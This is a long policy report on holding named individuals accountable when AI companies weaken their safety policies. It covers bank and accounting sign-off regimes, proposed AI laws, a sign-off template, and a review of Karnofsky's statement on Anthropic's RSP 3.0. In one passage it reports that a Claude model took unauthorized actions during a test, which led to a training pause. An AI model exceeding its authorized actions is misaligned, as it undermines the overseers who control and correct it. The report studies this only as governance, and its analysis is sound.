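Candor also doesn't excuse a company for hurting people. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI is about danger as well as deception, and a company that openly ran dangerous experiments could face the same claim. An individual can be liable for harm caused by their own negligence, even when they were working for someone else. But victims of an AI catastrophe who sued a policy's author would have to persuade a court that the author owed a duty to strangers. They would also find it as hard as any other critic to trace the harm to the policy change.

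The law therefore rewards candor, but it also attaches little penalty to weakening a policy. The reward for candor is worth having. If an author risked ruin by announcing a weaker policy, companies would have more reason to leave impressive policies on their websites and quietly stop following them, and outsiders would lose the chance to object.

Liability mostly depends on whether people told the truth about a decision, and seldom on whether they made it carefully. SB 53 requires a company to justify a change to its safety framework, but not to show that the change is safe. It also penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to put less in it to begin with. A company that expects to miss a safety standard can avoid the penalty by lowering the standard first.

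The law requires a company to publish its reasons for a material change to its legal framework, but the post can be unsigned, so readers may not learn whom to question. An employee who adds a personal explanation becomes the maker of those statements, and a plaintiff could quote them in court, possibly against the company too. Publishing his explanation probably added little to Karnofsky's legal risk, but a lawyer concerned only with protecting him would have told him not to do it.

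## Design a duty to sign for a policy change

A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person, without which a decision can't take effect. No AI law requires a sign-off before a company weakens its safety policy, but British banks and American public companies have worked under similar duties for years. Their experience is the best guide to how a sign-off might work at an AI company.

### What the signer attests to

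Anyone designing a sign-off has to decide who signs, what they attest to, who receives the document and what happens if it turns out to be wrong. The choice of what they attest to largely determines the other three, because people can honestly attest only to things they are in a position to know.

| What the signer attests | Who could know | What would make it wrong | Suitable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
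| The document describes the change accurately | The author | It leaves out a condition that the company is removing | Loss of the role, and a legal penalty if the omission was deliberate |
| The company took reasonable steps to check the effects | The officer responsible for the policy | The officer ignored test results or skipped a consultation | A fine or loss of equity |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The chief executive and the board, as a matter of judgment | Almost nothing that anyone could prove | Having to explain the judgment in public |

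The public would probably care most about the last row, which is also the hardest to sign. Nobody could honestly guarantee an acceptable risk during the "grey zone" Karnofsky expects. If the law punished signers whose judgment later proved wrong, careful people would refuse to sign and the company would look for someone more confident. It makes more sense to have the chief executive state a judgment with reasons, and to limit penalties to statements that someone can check.

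The board should receive the document before voting, while it can still stop the change. Publishing the document lets outsiders compare it with what happens later. Sending it to a federal agency would add the threat of prosecution without a new criminal law, since anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement on a matter within an agency's authority can already go to prison for up to five years.

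### How British banks assign responsibility

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in March 2016.

The regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. A bank writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, and a map of how the managers' responsibilities fit together, so that no important area lacks an owner. Regulators must approve each manager before the manager starts the job. If the bank then breaks a rule in that manager's area, a regulator can penalize the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

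The regulator has to prove this. The original plan would have required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016 before it took effect. A separate criminal offense, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail.

Anthropic already has part of this system, because it publishes the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer. But no regulator approves the officer or can fine them for doing the job carelessly.

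### The fine on Carlos Abarca

In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. The case depended on a single paragraph he had written for TSB's board (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023).

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, was moving its computer systems from Lloyds, its former parent, to a platform built by SABIS, an IT company owned by its new Spanish parent, Sabadell. Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS. A PRA rule required him to take reasonable steps to ensure his part of the bank met its regulatory obligations, including those on outsourcing.

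On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote in a letter that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter mentioned written assurances from three of its four critical suppliers. The fourth supplier's assurance arrived on April 10, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. The PRA later described the letter and the suppliers' assurances as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation".

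On April 17, Abarca gave the board a written attestation. In its one paragraph on SABIS, he passed on the company's confirmation and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He had not asked for an updated letter or checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' assurances. The letter wasn't in the board's papers.

TSB switched systems over the weekend of April 20–22. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve everything.

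The Bank of England summarized three failings by Abarca. He hadn't ensured that TSB kept reassessing SABIS, even though earlier, smaller launches had gone badly. He hadn't obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready, and he hadn't properly considered whether to investigate further before reassuring the board. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

The PRA based the fine on 15 percent of his income in the previous tax year, £777,356.86, to reflect the seriousness of the breach. That came to £116,600. He got 30 percent off for settling, so he owed £81,620, or about 38 days' income. The PRA fined TSB itself £18.9 million.

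Abarca's attestation gave the regulator a dated claim to compare with what he knew. But it seems to have made the board less careful, because the directors relied on his paragraph instead of asking for the letter. An AI company's board could make the same mistake if an officer vouched for a safety team's confidence in unfinished safeguards. A sign-off should therefore include the evidence, list whatever is incomplete, and disclose any ties between the signer and the people they vouch for. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, which may have made him more willing to trust SABIS.

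The PRA's reasoning in this case gives executives less reason than one might expect to respond by collecting as much paperwork as possible. Abarca already had a letter, and the suppliers' contracts met the outsourcing rules, but the PRA fined him because he hadn't tested the information in these documents. Still, a manager can't be sure which steps a regulator will later call reasonable, so some defensive paperwork is likely.

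The case also shows how slow the regime can be, since the fine came five years after the failure. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that Britain's other main financial regulator had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. If a regulator took five years to deal with an AI company's policy, the models it examined would be long obsolete.

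TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, left that September, but the PRA didn't fine him. Some people will see this as scapegoating, since the board made the final decision to go ahead. But the regime confines this kind of liability to senior managers, and regulators have used it against chief executives too. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley of Barclays about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

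### How American executives certify accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals bankrupted the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act requires a new signature on every annual and quarterly report.

Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each certify that they have reviewed the report. They also certify that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. Each accepts responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They confirm that they have recently evaluated those controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers.

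Section 906 requires a second, shorter certification with criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was willful.

An executive who has signed a statement that they read a document can't easily say later that they hadn't read it, as Amodei did about the leaked bill. But prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the new law, was acquitted in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

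Many companies now ask lower-level managers to certify their own figures before the chief executive signs. A safety policy would benefit from the same practice because it brings in people who know the facts. For example, the head of security could sign for what the security tests found. The practice can also shift blame downward, so the document should state that a specialist's signature doesn't reduce the responsibility of anyone who approves the change.

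The American certifications mainly target executives who lie, while the British duty also covers those who should have checked but didn't. The British standard seems better suited to an officer who proposes a weaker safety policy, because wishful thinking is more likely than fraud in that situation. But somebody has to judge what was reasonable, and AI companies have no regulator like the PRA, with years of experience of what a competent officer does.

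Good candidates might also refuse jobs with this much personal risk. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (2009), by James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang, reports that directors' pay rose after the act and premiums for their liability insurance doubled. Companies still filled their board seats, and boards became larger and more independent, but fewer directors were current executives of other companies. The act required much more than signatures, so certification alone probably had a smaller effect.

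AI companies could afford to pay more. The greater worry is that a conscientious officer might refuse to sign for a risk they couldn't measure, and someone less troubled by it might take the job. That is another reason to limit penalties to false statements and skipped steps.

### Whether signing changes conduct

The best evidence comes from auditors, because some countries began to require the partner in charge of an audit to sign or be named while others did not. Britain required partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in or after April 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, 2013) compared audits before and after the change.

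Carcello and Li found that companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulated profits, and were less likely to only just meet an earnings target. Auditors expressed formal reservations about accounts more often, and investors seemed to find reported earnings more informative. Audit fees also rose. Carcello and Li compared British companies with companies abroad to check that these changes weren't part of a worldwide trend.

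The United States chose disclosure instead. For audit reports issued from January 31, 2017, audit firms have had to file a form naming the partner, who doesn't have to sign the report personally. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li, Sarah Stein and Nicole Wright used several comparison groups to separate the rule's effect from other changes in auditing at the time, and found little evidence that the rule had affected audit quality or fees.

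Part of the explanation may be that signing feels more personal than being named on a form. It can't be the full explanation, because *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (2014), by Allen Blay and colleagues, found no clear improvement in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced a signature requirement.

The timing of the British rule probably matters more. It came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and comparisons with other countries can't fully correct for that because the crisis affected each country differently. American partners also had less room to improve by 2017, because federal inspectors had been reviewing their work for more than a decade and their clients' audit committees already knew who they were. Naming the partners on a form gave the public new information but did little to change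 the partners' incentives.

If that is right, a signature could matter more at an AI company, where few outsiders have any power over the people who write or approve safety policies. Researchers can look for manipulated earnings in thousands of companies' accounts, but there are only about a dozen AI safety policies, so they are unlikely to get a precise measure of the effect of signing them.

Evidence from British banks is more favorable but weaker. When the PRA evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. But banks have reasons to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and the evaluation had no comparison group.

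Designers can ignore the popular idea that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top. A widely cited 2012 paper reported this effect, but the same researchers couldn't reproduce it in larger experiments. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others found signs of fabricated data in one of its studies.

### What lawmakers and companies have proposed for AI

The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) criticizes AI companies for reporting on their own safety without independent checks or "personal liability for misrepresentation". California nearly required a personal certification in 2024.

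An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Amodei had tried to amend, would have required developers of the largest models to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with it. Critics warned that founders could go to prison for honest mistakes about an unpredictable technology. Supporters answered that perjury covers only deliberate lies. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause in August 2024, a month before the governor vetoed the bill.

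The amended bill still required an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including what materials they had reviewed. This description was arguably more valuable than the threat of perjury, because it would have supplied what was missing from Abarca's paragraph. California's SB 53, which became law the following year, does not require such a signature.

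The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the British map of responsibilities. Companies that sign it agree to divide responsibility for severe risks among board-level overseers, executives responsible for managing the risks, staff who monitor them, and people who provide independent assurance. They don't have to publish anyone's name or get a personal signature when they loosen their framework, and any fine falls on the company.

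The most developed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still in committee in September, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January. A large developer that materially changed its safety framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days, much as under SB 53, but nobody would have to sign it.

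The bill does require signatures from outsiders. Each large developer would need an annual audit of whether it was following its framework, and the lead auditor would have to sign and certify the results. The largest developers would also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework was good enough. The organization's lead partner would certify that each report was accurate, omitted nothing material and was free of conflicts of interest. If the report recommended changes, the partner would also sign an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate.

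It is odd to require a signature from the person who checks a safety framework but not from the person who decides to weaken it. Licensed verifiers would also risk little by signing. They could lose their licenses, but the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

Executives would face personal criminal liability only for violating an order from the secretary of commerce to stop or restrict work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully violated the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. Weakening a safety policy would not trigger this penalty unless it also broke such an order. Ordinary violations would cost the developer up to $1 million a day each.

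The bill may also prevent states from requiring an executive to sign the published justification. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. A signature requirement would probably count as a transparency duty.

Anthropic's proposals put their main duties on companies. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for civil penalties tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, picks out three parts of the company's leaked draft bill, on outside evaluators, blocking dangerous models and overriding state laws. None gives a named executive a duty. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any federal standard,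 which would make their signatures worth less than those under the FRONTIER Act.

Personal responsibility doesn't seem to have featured much in the argument over the draft. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered four complaints from critics, which concerned state laws, model blocking, risk thresholds and updates.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further on most subjects, proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing frontier development. None of these is specifically about individuals, although Amodei writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, would make a sign-off more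 useful because they could check whether the signer had taken the steps described. Anthropic says it has begun working with some.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, goes much further on liability but still applies it to companies. Under its model bill, a frontier developer would pay for catastrophic harm caused by its AI even if the developer had been careful. That would give the company a strong reason to supervise whoever changes its safety policy, but the public might never learn who made the change.

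OpenAI has changed its internal procedures instead. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Each review would be a natural point for a named official to sign. But these steps govern models, and a company could review every model carefully and still loosen the standard that the reviewers apply.

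### A one-page sign-off

A company could adopt the following version of the duty to sign without waiting for a law. It would apply to any change that removes or loosens a condition in the company's safety policy, even if the same revision strengthens other conditions.

1. **Change.** On [date], we will remove or loosen this condition: [old wording]. The new wording is [new wording].
2. **Reasons.** We are doing this because [reasons]. We considered and rejected [alternatives].
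3. **Effect.** The old condition would have applied to [models or situations]. Without it, we will be free to [action].
4. **Evidence.** The board has read [documents], including the strongest internal objection in its author's own words. These tests or safeguards are unfinished: [list].
5. **Notice.** We announced the proposal on [date], [number] days before it takes effect. These people may have relied on the old condition: [groups].
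6. **Interests.** The signers have these financial interests in the company, and these family or reporting ties to one another or to directors: [list].
7. **Author.** I led the drafting. Items 1 to 3 are accurate and omit nothing important that I know of. I [had / did not have] the power to stop this change. [Name, signature, date]
8. **Responsible officer.** I checked items 3 to 5 by [steps]. I could have refused to propose this change. [Name, signature, date]
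9. **Chief executive.** I have read both versions of the policy and the evidence. I judge the remaining risk acceptable because [reasons]. I would propose reversing the change if [event]. [Name, signature, date]
10. **Board.** These directors voted for the change: [names]. These voted against or stepped aside: [names]. We will review it on [date].

The company should publish the page before the change takes effect. It could remove details that would help an attacker, but it should mark each gap and show the full version to the board and any outside reviewer.

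For version 3.0, Karnofsky's post would have supplied most of items 2 and 3. The signers would have had to decide whether to give the reason as a collective action problem, as the official text does, as design flaws in the old policy, as Karnofsky does, or as both. They would have disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president under item 6, and item 10 would have shown whether she voted. Item 5 would have been embarrassing because Anthropic gave the public no notice.

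The author's statement is narrow so that Karnofsky, for example, could vouch for the description of the change without facing a penalty for the board's decision. The same limit protects junior staff, who should sign only for facts they have checked themselves. If the responsible officer refuses to sign, the company should send the reasons to the board and disclose the refusal. Otherwise it could quietly find someone else to sign, as Morton Thiokol did the night before the *Challenger* launch.

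A fine modeled on Abarca's would be too small. For a chief executive with a $1 million salary and $500 million in shares, a fine of 15 percent of salary would be $150,000, or 0.03 percent of the value of the shares. The company could instead hold back part of each approver's unvested equity for two or three years. An approver would lose it if an independent reviewer found that they had knowingly signed a false statement or hadn't taken the steps they described, but not for an honest judgment that turned out badly. A founder whose shares have all vested would have to agree to put some of them at risk.

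Karnofsky would probably object that these requirements make a bad policy harder to correct. If weakening a policy requires four sets of signatures and leaving it alone requires none, a nervous officer will leave it alone, even when everyone at the company knows they can't meet it.

The company can reduce this problem by also requiring signatures on the policy it already has. Once a year, and whenever the company reissues the policy, the officer and the chief executive would sign a statement that they still intend to follow it, that they believe the company can, and that they have disclosed any serious plan to replace it. Someone would then have had to sign for version 2.2 in May 2025, when Karnofsky had been pushing for three months to replace the policy. A signer could have refused, or told the public that the commitment to pause was under review. Either would have helped people decide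 whether to rely on that commitment.

If a safeguard itself turned out to be dangerous, the company should be able to suspend it at once on the officer's signature and complete the rest of the page within a week. If nobody completed the page by then, the safeguard would come back into force unless the board voted to extend the suspension.

A company might also avoid the form by describing a weakening of the policy as a clarification. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could decide disputed cases, since its members have no financial stake in the company. Any employee should be able to ask the Trust for a ruling.

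Congress could establish part of this duty with a small amendment to the FRONTIER Act, which already requires a published justification for a material change. The amendment would require the chief executive to sign that justification and describe what they had read and checked before approving the change.

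## Write a claim of responsibility that can be checked

People can make useful claims of responsibility without a law or a company form. Karnofsky wrote his voluntarily, and the next person to lead the weakening of a safety policy could do the same. If their company used the one-page form from "Design a duty to sign for a policy change", they would already have most of the material. They could also include things the company couldn't demand, such as what they will do if the change turns out badly.

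### Eight things to include

The checklist below is original to this report, and no law or professional society uses it. It draws on the findings of the earlier steps to list what a writer can put in a statement and a reader can look for.

1. The change and its cost. Put the old condition next to the new one and say what could get worse. Readers can't weigh a decision if they hear only about its benefits.
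2. Who did what. Say what you did, who proposed the change and who approved it. Otherwise the people who could have stopped it may face fewer questions than you do, as "Identify what is claimed and who made the decision" explains.
3. Reasons and evidence. Include the best objection your colleagues raised, because outsiders can't tell whether silent staff agreed ("Check whether people inside could object").
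4. Interests. List your financial stake and family ties, which readers need to know whenever they have to take your word for something ("Weigh what the author stands to lose and to gain"). All four codes in "Test the conduct against professional codes of ethics" require this too.
5. People who relied on the old policy. Say who they are and what warning they got, because the company may owe them something even if the change was right ("Establish what was owed to people who relied on the old policy").
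6. Predictions with dates. Without a date, you can always say that a prediction hasn't come true yet.
7. A consequence you accept in advance. You have to supply this yourself, because the law attaches little penalty to an openly announced weakening ("Find out where the law already holds individuals liable").
8. An outside judge. People who grade their own predictions tend to be generous.

A statement can be honest and informative without the last three items, but it will be hard to check later whether the writer was right.

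### How Karnofsky's post does

| Item | His words | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Change and cost | "implied unilateral commitments"; the new incentive is "Not as strong" | Mostly met. He names what Anthropic removed and concedes that staff may feel less pressure, but doesn't estimate how much risk this could add |
| Who did what | "have led the way in developing the new RSP" | Half met. His own part is clear, but he doesn't say who approved the change |
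| Reasons and evidence | "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either" | Met, though much of the evidence is his own experience, and the trial behind this remark had no published results yet |
| Interests | "All views are my own, not Anthropic's." | Mostly missed. He discloses his job but not his marriage or his equity |
| People who relied | "Anthropic is responsible for that" | Half met. He admits that the old policy gave a misleading impression, but doesn't discuss anyone who acted on it |
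| Dated predictions | "Time will tell." | Mostly missed. He gives no date by which the new policy should have proved itself |
| Consequence | "leadership will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this" | Missed. This is about missed Roadmap goals, not about his own claim |
| Outside judge | "I welcome feedback on these, of course!" | Missed. Anyone may comment, but nobody has the job of deciding whether he was right |

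The post is much better than this table might suggest, because it most fully meets the item that takes the most work. Karnofsky explains how the old policy affected daily decisions, what he had expected in 2023 and why he rejected several alternatives. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same complaint would be unfair to Karnofsky, who does argue for his position.

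He also admits his doubts. He doesn't think it would "have obviously been the wrong call" to keep the old policy until Anthropic had to use its escape clause, and he says he can't be confident that the Roadmap will work. These admissions, which are rare in company announcements, show critics where he thinks his case is weakest.

Karnofsky could have disclosed his interests in one sentence. He might have objected on principle to the last three items, since he thinks commitments about the future are risky when the world changes quickly. But his argument is mainly about commitments that force a company to act. A dated prediction doesn't force Anthropic to do anything, and a consequence that falls on Karnofsky himself leaves the company as flexible as before.

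He also makes a stronger argument, that the old policy distorted risk assessments because an honest finding could have had such serious consequences. If his job depended on outsiders finding the Risk Reports candid, he might be tempted to choose friendly reviewers or argue over definitions. That is a good reason to keep the consequence mild and let someone else choose the judge, but not to omit the consequence and the judge altogether.

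### Mowshowitz's promise

Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. He named an event that would count against him and said what he would do if it happened, which is more than Karnofsky does. Admitting error is a small penalty, but it suits a commentator whose influence depends on being right.

His promise is vague too. He doesn't say how long "extended" is, how he would measure the cost or who would decide. This already matters, because Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a significant cost. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, thinks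 that moving researchers from capabilities work to safety is also costly. But Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement.

He could fix most of this with one more sentence. For example, he could say that he will concede if Anthropic delays its most capable model by at least three months while a competitor releases a better one.

### What readers can check so far

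Even without dates, Karnofsky's post lets readers check four things:

- whether the Roadmap drives work
- whether external review comes before Anthropic has to have it
- whether other companies publish Risk Reports
- whether his private note on when to pause appears

More than nine months after version 3.0, the Roadmap looks fairly good. Anthropic launched its ambitious research projects by April, then replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. That was sensible, since launching a project is much easier than finishing one.

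Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a harder goal. The company pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February it set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all those participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 1, 2027. It finished on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programs it had run between April and September.

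This supports Karnofsky's claim, because he predicted that ambitious but achievable goals would get work done. The support is only modest, since Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the team might have built the system anyway. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic says falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but readers will learn more about the strength of that pressure when a goal gets in the way of a product. One deadline is close. The October Roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

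No other company seems to have adopted Risk Reports in Anthropic's form. OpenAI's new safety cases cover some of the same topics, but OpenAI presented them as part of its own review process. This counts slightly against Karnofsky's hopes, though nine months isn't long for a competitor to copy a document that takes a lot of work and invites criticism.

He doesn't seem to have published his private note either, though he never promised to. Its absence matters more now than in February because Anthropic has since started to slow down in practice, and outsiders still can't compare its decisions with his view of when it should slow down.

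### External review and METR's criticism

Karnofsky wrote in February that external review of the first Risk Report was under way. He also suggested that a revision such as version 3.1 might lower the capability threshold for required review. Four revisions later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still does not lower the threshold.

Outsiders did examine Anthropic's work before it reached that threshold. The company invited METR's researchers to look at internal data and interview staff. According to Ortutay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. METR also reviewed the August Risk Report and published its review in November. This may not have been the formal procedure, in which Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of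 receiving a report, but it is evidence for Karnofsky's view that Anthropic would seek outside scrutiny before it had to.

METR's review is evidence against Karnofsky on another point. He had expected Risk Reports to be more honest once a frank answer no longer triggered a shutdown. Anthropic removed that penalty six months before the August report, but METR concluded that the report still understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, which was the question the penalty had applied to.

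An understatement isn't necessarily dishonest. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, so the August report may have been out of date. But the company was also preparing to sell shares and had other reasons to sound reassuring. Removing one source of pressure evidently wasn't enough to make the report accurate.

This seems to be the most important evidence so far about Karnofsky's claim. It also shows why he was right to want external review, because without outside reviewers the public might not have learned that the report was wrong.

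The next test is the Risk Report due by about February 2027. Readers can check whether it corrects the August estimate and whether an outsider reviews it.

### The later versions of the policy

Anthropic has kept changing the policy since version 3.0, as Karnofsky said it would. Most of the changes up to version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, aren't relevant to his claim. They set coverage dates for Risk Reports, require Anthropic to disclose when it redacts something, and redefine the threshold for new biological weapons.

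Two changes matter more. In versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic clarified when AI has sped up research enough to cross the upper threshold, and both times it chose the reading that is harder to meet. Since version 3.1, AI has to double overall progress, not just researchers' productivity. Since version 3.4, the threshold doesn't apply if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic says this is what it had meant, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That difficulty supports Karnofsky's argument that it is hard to write good commitments in advance. But a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it has a lot of control over when its obligations begin.

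Version 3.4 also weakens the policy slightly. Anthropic used to promise to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. But the policy relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version hides too much. The changelog includes the reason for the change but not the names of the people who drafted or approved it. Karnofsky's claim covers version 3.0, so nobody appears to have taken responsibility for this change.

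### The threshold and the pauses

Karnofsky's post contains one forecast with a date. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the old policy's upper thresholds within two years. It took less than nine months to reach something close to one of those thresholds. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

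The definition has changed since version 2.2, so the comparison is rough. But if Anthropic had kept the old policy, it would probably have had to stop that autumn, use its exception, or show that it could protect its models from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky was right that the problem was urgent. His critics can reply that Anthropic dropped the promise less than a year before it would have mattered. Both points make his claim of responsibility matter more, because the change he led probably affected what the company did in 2026.

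Anthropic slowed down several times without the promise. In mid-August, the company said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026)). In one, a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions during a test. By September 1, Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

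Amodei announced on November 30 that the next model would be delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that it would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days.

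These steps count against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down after dropping its promise, and they fit Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without such a promise. Anthropic had already stated in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought it should.

They fit less well with Karnofsky's forecasts about pauses. He didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The November delay was unilateral, but Amodei presented it as a new decision, not one the policy required, so the forecast may still be technically correct. Karnofsky also expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". Investors evidently didn't react that way, though a six-week delay is much milder than the pause he had in mind, and one day's share price reflects a lot of other news.

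Some outsiders wanted more than Amodei's essay proposed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", so Karnofsky's arguments about what a pause would signal remain mostly untested.

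Amodei's explanation of the delay is close to the logic of the old policy. Anthropic decided that its next models required better security and alignment than it had, so it waited. The difference is that Anthropic set this standard in the autumn of 2026 and will decide for itself in January whether it has met the standard. Under the old policy, outsiders would have had more information for judging whether Anthropic was keeping its word.

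### An illustration of a fuller claim

The statement below was written for this report to show how Karnofsky could have covered all eight items in February 2026. He didn't write it, and the predictions, the consequence and the judge are invented.

> I led the drafting of version 3.0 and pushed for it for a year. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed it, and the board approved it. It removes our promise to pause if our safeguards fall behind. The downside is that we may now train a model we would once have held back. My reasons and evidence are below. I am married to Anthropic's president, and my spouse and I own a large stake in the company. Some people may have joined or supported Anthropic because of the old promise, and we gave them no notice. By February 2027, we will have met most Roadmap goals due by then, and our Risk Reports will contain no serious understatement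 of risk. A reviewer chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust will judge both predictions. If either is wrong, I will publish an account of what I got wrong and let someone else lead the next revision.

With this wording, METR's November review would already have required the judge to decide whether the understatement of Anthropic's acceleration was also a serious understatement of risk. Karnofsky might win that argument, but he would have to convince someone other than himself, and everyone would know the consequences if he lost.

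It would be unfair to grade him against predictions chosen with hindsight. The illustration only shows that a checkable claim can be short and doesn't require certainty. He could have picked easier predictions or given a probability for each, and readers could then have judged how much he was risking.

The consequence is deliberately mild. If Karnofsky had to leave Anthropic instead, he would have a strong reason to defend every Risk Report, and the company might lose the person who understands the policy best. Letting someone else lead the next revision would reduce his influence somewhat and give the policy a new author once his judgment had proved unreliable. Someone with a large financial stake could also promise to give up part of it, though the judge would then need to be especially independent.

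An existing institution could be the judge. Anthropic already commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover substance, but the Trust could ask the same reviewer or another one to answer two more questions. METR would have the expertise, but it developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, so it might not be the best choice for judging him personally.

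### Three ways a claim can fail

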